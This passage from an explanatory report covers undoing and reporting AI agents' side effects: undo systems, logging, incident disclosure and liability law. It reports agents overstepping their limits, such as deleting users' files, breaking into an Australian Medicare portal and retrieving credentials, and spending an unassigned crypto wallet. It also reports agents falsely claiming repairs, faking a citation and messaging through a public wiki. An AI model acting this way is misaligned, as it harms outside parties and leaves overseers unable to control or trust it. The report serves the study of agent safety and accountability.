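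To test retries, Sah and colleagues let the requests in 12 workflows succeed but withheld the replies. Plain retries duplicated an effect in 53% of runs. Idempotency keys lowered the rate only to 45%, because only three of the 12 services supported them. On those three, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. On five services with no protection, every run produced a duplicate.

The main tests used small open models, but even a more capable model can't make a service recognise a key. A better agent could check whether the first charge exists before retrying, which is the best option when the service doesn't support keys. Neither keys nor checking stops an unwanted action that the agent takes only once. For example, each of the 240 reminders is for a different invoice, so each would have its own key and all would be sent.

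### Snapshots, backups and transactions

A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment. It is quick to make, but it is often stored in the same account as the original, where an agent that can delete one can delete both. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a deletion that could be undone. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them only because Dropbox kept older versions that Claude could not reach.

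A backup should therefore need a credential that the agent doesn't have. Somebody also has to check that the backup works. After his accident, Grigorev began keeping backups in more places and testing every day that he could restore them.

Databases can also undo recent changes without a backup. A transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE customer = 1042;
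-- the agent expected 3 changed rows, but the database reports 3,000
ROLLBACK;
```

The rollback restores all 3,000 rows, but it can't recall an email the script has already sent. Programmers solve this with an outbox, a table of messages waiting to go out. The script adds its email to that table inside the transaction, and a separate program sends it after the transaction commits. If the script rolls the transaction back, the email is removed from the table and never sent. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends this idea to an agent's whole task. The task commits only if it meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the task's effects or compensates for them.

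### Undo for agents

GoEX, a program for running agents' actions, is an early attempt to let users undo many kinds of action. Patil and colleagues argue that people usually find it easier to judge a result than the code that will produce it, so users should be able to look at the result and then keep it or undo it.

For each API call, GoEX looks for a matching undo action in a table, and if it finds none, it has the language model write one. It then records whether the undo worked, so that the model should not repeat its mistakes. Even one mistake can do serious harm, though, if it affects a company's only database. GoEX uses git for files and offers two options for databases. It can hold a transaction open until the user decides, which guarantees a clean undo but slows the database down, or it can make the change at once and rely on an undo command from the model.

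GoEX first tests the undo command on a small fake database that the model generates from the structure of the real one. If the real database emails customers whenever a record changes and the fake one doesn't, the undo will pass the test and then send a second round of emails when it runs on the real database.

Patil and colleagues accept that some actions, such as sending email, can't be undone. For these, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting credentials, so an agent asked to send a Slack message gets the Slack key but not the key for the user's bank. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped with the invoices, because the agent needed the billing key for its task. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure how often the undo works.

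Several systems from 2026 do come with measurements. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines undoing actions with delaying them. A developer writes a short adapter for each tool, declaring among other things whether its action is reversible. If an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the confirmation email until they have all succeeded. If one fails, it cancels the others in reverse order and discards the email.

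In 500 trials that should have ended without an email, Atomix sent none. A system that relied only on compensating actions sent 400, and one that restored the agent to an earlier point and continued from there sent 200. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that it should have sent. With faults injected into 30% of tool calls, it finished 17 of 30 customer-service tasks cleanly. Restoring the agent to an earlier point did about as well, with 16, while the other methods finished two at most. Atomix required only 17 lines of code per adapter and added only microseconds to each call.

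Atomix depends on correct labels. When the researchers mislabelled the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. A developer who misread `remind` as a lookup would make the same mistake in the adapter. Even with a correct label, Atomix would have held the 240 reminders in the invoice task and then released them, because the script finished without errors. Atomix protects against tasks that fail halfway, but the developer has to add a check for tasks that finish but do too much.

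*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's whole task before releasing any of its effects. It applies changes to a shadow copy of the user's files, holds external actions in an outbox, and records which results the agent used in which later steps. It then compares the task with the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's rules. This can reveal problems that no single step shows, such as a Slack message based on a log that contained a secret key.

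Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in a test, while adapters modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed these tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Undoing a failed task took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue properly in all 15 checks. The prototype has to copy the working files before it runs a command, which takes longer for a large project. The undo covers only local changes, so once Cordon has released an email, it can only keep a record for whoever has to deal with the consequences.

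In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) pair each tool with a compensating one that offsets it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". RAC logs every tool call. After a failure, it retries, then looks for an alternative, and finally runs the compensating actions in reverse order. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, adding RAC to an ordinary agent raised its success rate from 82% to 97%. The agent took about the same time but used 60% more tokens.

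A harder test required the agent to book flights for three people, with the third booking rigged to fail, and then cancel the first two. RAC left no bookings behind in two of three runs. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, it failed all three, though so few runs are weak evidence of which model is better. A more serious weakness is that RAC treats a tool as harmless if it can't find a compensating action for it. It therefore treats irreversible actions as harmless, since they have no compensating action.

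Ordinary agent products offer much less. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) looked for public evidence on 38 agent products and tools and 12 research systems. None of the 38 could compensate for what an agent had done to outside systems. In 128 reports of people using a recovery feature in real work, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the rest were unclear. Rolling back the agent's changes worked fully in one of 15 reports. The reports can't be used to estimate failure rates, because most are complaints on GitHub and few people write one when undo works. Logs had the best record, with no failures in 25 reports, since a log at least lets a person see what happened and repair it.

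### Where undoing fails

Undoing a change may not be enough if other people have already acted on it. Suppose an agent lowers the price of a $90 jacket to $9, and 40 customers order one before the shop notices. The shop can quickly restore the price, but it still has to honour or cancel the orders. Restoring a whole database can do further damage. If the agent makes its mistake at 1 p.m. and at 2 p.m. the shop restores a snapshot taken at noon, it also loses every genuine order placed since noon. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that compensating for actions is harder when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's actions may affect the others' work.

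Undoing an action can also have side effects. Cancelling a flight may cost a fee, and apologizing for 240 mistaken reminders means sending another 240 emails. In some cases the undo does more harm than the mistake. Hapuarachchi cites a user of the coding agent Aider who undid a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work as well. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that tried to reverse an error by deleting what it took for a temporary backup but was actually the developer's home directory. When Perera and colleagues tested their repaired version of an earlier system, SagaLLM, without its usual limits, it got stuck revising its plan and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions.

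Finally, an agent may report that it has undone a change when it hasn't. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstated success made up 69.3% of the false claims. Some false reports are honest mistakes. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs the agent reported the fault as resolved, each time after a check that succeeded before the fault came back. Agents may also make a real repair and later undo it, as they did in 13 of 84 runs on one set of tasks in *SecondChance* (2026).

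A separate program should therefore confirm the undo in the affected service's own records, and check again later. In *Incident-Arena*, checks of the actual outcome caught all 11 false reports. The agent also needs an accurate record of what went wrong. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) tested different ways of giving an agent the correct value after a mistake. The recovery rate was 51% with a neutral note and 66% with a truthful note beside the original error. Rewriting the record as if the agent had done the step correctly lowered the rate from 50% to 44%. Software that summarises a long session should therefore keep the mistake in the summary, at least until somebody has confirmed the repair.

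## Finding out, telling those affected and deciding who is responsible

An effect has to be discovered before anyone can undo or offset it. Discovering effects on third parties can take months, because two organisations each hold only part of the evidence. In the invoice example, the company sees a finished task and a correct list. The billing service has a record of 240 reminders but nothing to show that they were a mistake. The customers see an ordinary demand for payment and assume that somebody sent it on purpose.

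Automatic checks on an agent's work can miss side effects too. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that got past a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. A second model, which graded the answers, did not consistently flag this behaviour and marked some of the answers correct.

The request doesn't reliably identify its sender either. A web server typically receives an internet address, any credential the sender supplied, and a label that the program gives itself. The address often belongs to a cloud company with thousands of customers, and every script that uses the Python library `requests` has the same default label. A credential identifies an account but not a particular agent or task, and a public form like the one in Philadelphia doesn't require a credential.

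The HTTP standard recommends that automated programs give a contact address in a header called `From`, which takes a few lines:

```python
headers = {
    "User-Agent": "AcmeInvoiceAgent/1.0 (run r-7f31)",
    "From": "agents@acme.example",
}
```

If an agent's web requests carry a header that identifies the run and gives a contact address for the company operating it, a site owner who finds a strange entry can write to the company and quote the run. But common libraries don't add this header by default, and anyone can put a false address in it unless the site also requires a digital signature. Some sites block programs that identify themselves as agents, which gives operators a reason to leave the header out.

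### What a useful log contains

An operator who wants to find unwanted effects needs a record of every request. For the invoice script, one entry might be:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-30T09:14:03Z",
  "task": "weekly overdue list, requested by finance",
  "run": "r-7f31",
  "destination": "api.billing.example",
  "credential": "billing-live-01",
  "request": "POST /invoices/1042/remind",
  "response": "200, reminder sent"
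}
```

The destination and request show what the script attempted, and the response shows whether the service did it. The credential field holds the key's name, never the key itself, so a reviewer can see whether the script was using the live account or staging. The reviewer also needs the task to judge whether anybody had asked for the reminder that went out. In the notation of the first section, the other fields record *E*, and the task is the best available evidence of *A*.

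A transcript, the record of what the model wrote and read, can't replace this log. The transcript of next Monday's run would contain the command `python list_overdue.py` and a list of invoices, but none of the POST requests. A program outside the sandbox, such as the broker that holds the key, should write the log. It handles requests that the script never prints, and the agent can't edit its records. A network proxy can keep such a log only if it decrypts the traffic.

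Full logs contain customers' data, so the operator has to protect them and will want to delete them fairly soon. But deleting them after 30 days would have destroyed the evidence in several of the cases here before anyone looked for it.

Somebody also has to read the logs and act on them. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to ask whether anyone had collected network logs during the security exercises in which Claude broke into real systems, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The first incident was in April, and Anthropic began searching for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar also pointed out that an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May, but nobody had escalated it.

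### Searching old transcripts

OpenAI's search began after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. It covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). People can't read that many transcripts, so a developer has to filter them in stages, as Anthropic did with its 481 million.

Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose a billion runs contain 20 serious incidents. A checker that wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000 will raise about 100,000 false alarms. A second checker that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of those leaves about 100, few enough for people to read. But if each checker catches 90% of the real incidents and their mistakes are independent, the two together catch

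0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,

or about 16 of the 20. A company that reports no further incidents may therefore still have missed some.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model was researching how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It had trouble finding the figures. After it failed to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia, with statistics about the country's universal health insurance.

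Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account, in which the model gained non-public access, ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI had not authorised any of this. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the breach happened during training and that the model lacked the safeguards of its public products.

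| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The model enters the site and writes files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 89 |
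| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach in New York | 97 |

As with the Philadelphia tip, most of the delay came before the developer noticed anything. The 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email are harder to excuse. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

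The notice was inaccurate despite the wait. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company reported in a public post later that month that the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might have left exposed passwords in use. A short early warning, followed by corrections, would have been more useful to Services Australia.

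The Australian side lost time as well. Services Australia took five days to tell the cyber agency, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the email for nine days. OpenAI could have avoided some of this delay by telephoning the agency's security staff. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and says Altman did not mention the incident.

Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the model had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). That is probably right, but it is based on OpenAI's account and the government's belief. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's activity logs.

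It is less clear how much of the access was a break-in. The news site The Record found that the portal allowed guests and that the portal's own code sent visitors' queries to a guest address. It also suggested that the written files might be chart images, which the portal creates whenever somebody requests a chart. If so, a visitor who only wanted to read would have created the same kind of files. But The Record published its analysis before OpenAI's fuller post, and OpenAI's email describes a small test file that the model created and read back, which doesn't sound like a chart.

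OpenAI's models had also reached three other Australian agencies. The company did not tell one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, until 24 September. It said the activity fell below its disclosure thresholds because the statistics the agents retrieved seemed to be public. But the agents had also tried and failed to bypass the institute's access controls, which a website's owner would normally want to know about.

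OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in October. OpenAI also offered the affected agencies technical support and credits.

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, but has not published the review. It plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation should reach parliament in 2027. Until then, the recommendations create no new duty to report, according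 to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

### What OpenAI discloses voluntarily

On 16 September, a week before Albanese's speech, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six cases. By 16 October it had published 19 cases. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another, a user asked for a list of large lakes with a browser citation. The agent worked out the answer in Python, then uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite it.

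These reports are useful to anyone who builds or runs agents, and few companies publish anything similar. But the framework serves researchers more than the people affected. According to *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI will prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. A tenth false tip to a police force would not fit any of these categories, even though it would matter to the police as much as the first.

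The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI can leave cases out, as Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. OpenAI promised the framework after outsiders revealed that its agents were using a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

### Which incidents a developer must report

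California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers four situations:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
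- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses much the same definition but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

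Neither law would have required anyone to report the Philadelphia tip, the PocketOS deletion or, on the known facts, the Medicare access. Nobody was hurt, and the losses were far below $1 billion. If detectives had injured a suspect because of a false tip, SB 53 might have applied, though lawyers could dispute whether submitting a form counts as a loss of control.

A broader definition would not have solved the Medicare problem, because the deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident. If counted from 12 August, a 15-day limit would have shortened the 84-day delay before notice by 14 days, and a 72-hour limit would have shortened it by 26. The reports also go to state officials, and neither law requires the developer to tell the owner of the affected system.

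Data-protection law covers some ordinary accidents. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a personal data breach includes the accidental loss or destruction of personal data. The organisation that controls the data must tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the car-rental businesses had been European, PocketOS would have had to tell them about the loss without undue delay, and they might have had to report the missing bookings. American states' breach laws mostly concern unauthorised people obtaining personal information, so they usually don't cover deletions.

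| Rule | Who reports | False police tip | Deleted bookings database |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Model developer | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Large model developer | No | No |
| EU data-protection law | Whoever controls the personal data | Probably not | Yes, if the loss may put people at risk |

### Who may have to pay

Some of the law is settled. An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. An operator whose agent rents servers therefore generally owes the bill, and any reduction, like the one AWS gave in the DN42 case, is goodwill. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answers, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

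Beyond this, responsibility depends mostly on contracts. The rental businesses had a contract with PocketOS, which had dealings with Cursor and Railway. Software contracts usually cap what the seller owes, often at the fees the customer has paid. To use invented numbers, if a rental business lost $5,000 that Saturday and its contract capped claims at $300, it would bear the other $4,700. A stranger who receives a false message has no contract with anyone involved.

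Such a person would have to claim negligence, which means showing that somebody owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and so caused their loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as a formula. A party is careless if

*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it and *L* the resulting loss. This resembles the earlier rule for when an agent should ask a person, except that *L* includes losses to outsiders. If moving a token out of an agent's reach takes $20 of staff time and prevents a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 loss, *PL* is $100 and leaving the token there is careless. Courts don't calculate this precisely, but published accidents make it harder for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the next one.

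Many courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship. A claim by a police department or a volunteer programmer for wasted hours would often fail for that reason. Courts differ on whether lost data counts as property damage.

How to divide the loss among the companies involved is mostly a matter of argument:

| Party | The case for making it pay | Its reply |
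|---|---|---|
| Operator | It chose the task, supplied the access and benefits from the work | It relied on a product sold for this purpose |
| Model developer | It trained the model and knows most about how often it oversteps | It can't see or control the access that each customer gives |
| Tool maker | It chose the default permissions and wrote the agent's instructions | The user could have chosen stricter settings |
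| Service provider | It carried out an irreversible request without a delay | It received a valid credential and did what its documentation describes |

The operator's reply is weakest against an outsider, who had no say in choosing the product. It is stronger against the tool maker, particularly if the maker advertised protection that the tool lacked. The developer's reply doesn't apply to the Medicare or Philadelphia cases, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models and so were also the operators.

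New EU rules will make manufacturers liable for defects in products, including software, sold after 9 December 2026, and victims won't have to prove carelessness. But the rules cover lost data only if the owner doesn't use it professionally, so a person could claim for lost family photographs, but a company couldn't claim for lost bookings.

### Whether anyone has committed a crime

Legislators wrote computer-access laws with human intruders in mind. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the Medicare access in June. The offence also requires the data to be behind some form of access control, so The Record's finding about guest access could matter. Ciaran Martin, the former head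 of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was still unclear whether the incident was a hack.

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also concerns intentional access. It lets some victims sue, but not over the negligent design of software. A model developer could argue that a claim about a badly trained agent is a claim about negligent design, while a victim could reply that it concerns what the company did with the agent.

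The Australian review's *Terms of Reference* covered whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. The Guardian, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. When a reporter asked Albanese whether this was because the company had broken no law, he did not answer directly.

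The review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a model does harm and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone knew about the access. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke argued that no company should be able to plead that it "didn't know the computer was loaded." The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable, because fines have little effect on companies this rich.

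The offence, as described, targets the developer even when a customer's carelessness contributed more to the harm, so much would depend on what counts as a reasonable step. Fear of prosecution would also give companies less reason to search their own records, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare access. The review therefore also suggested legal protections for developers who report incidents and near misses. But a company that never searches would have nothing to report, so the law would also have to require monitoring.
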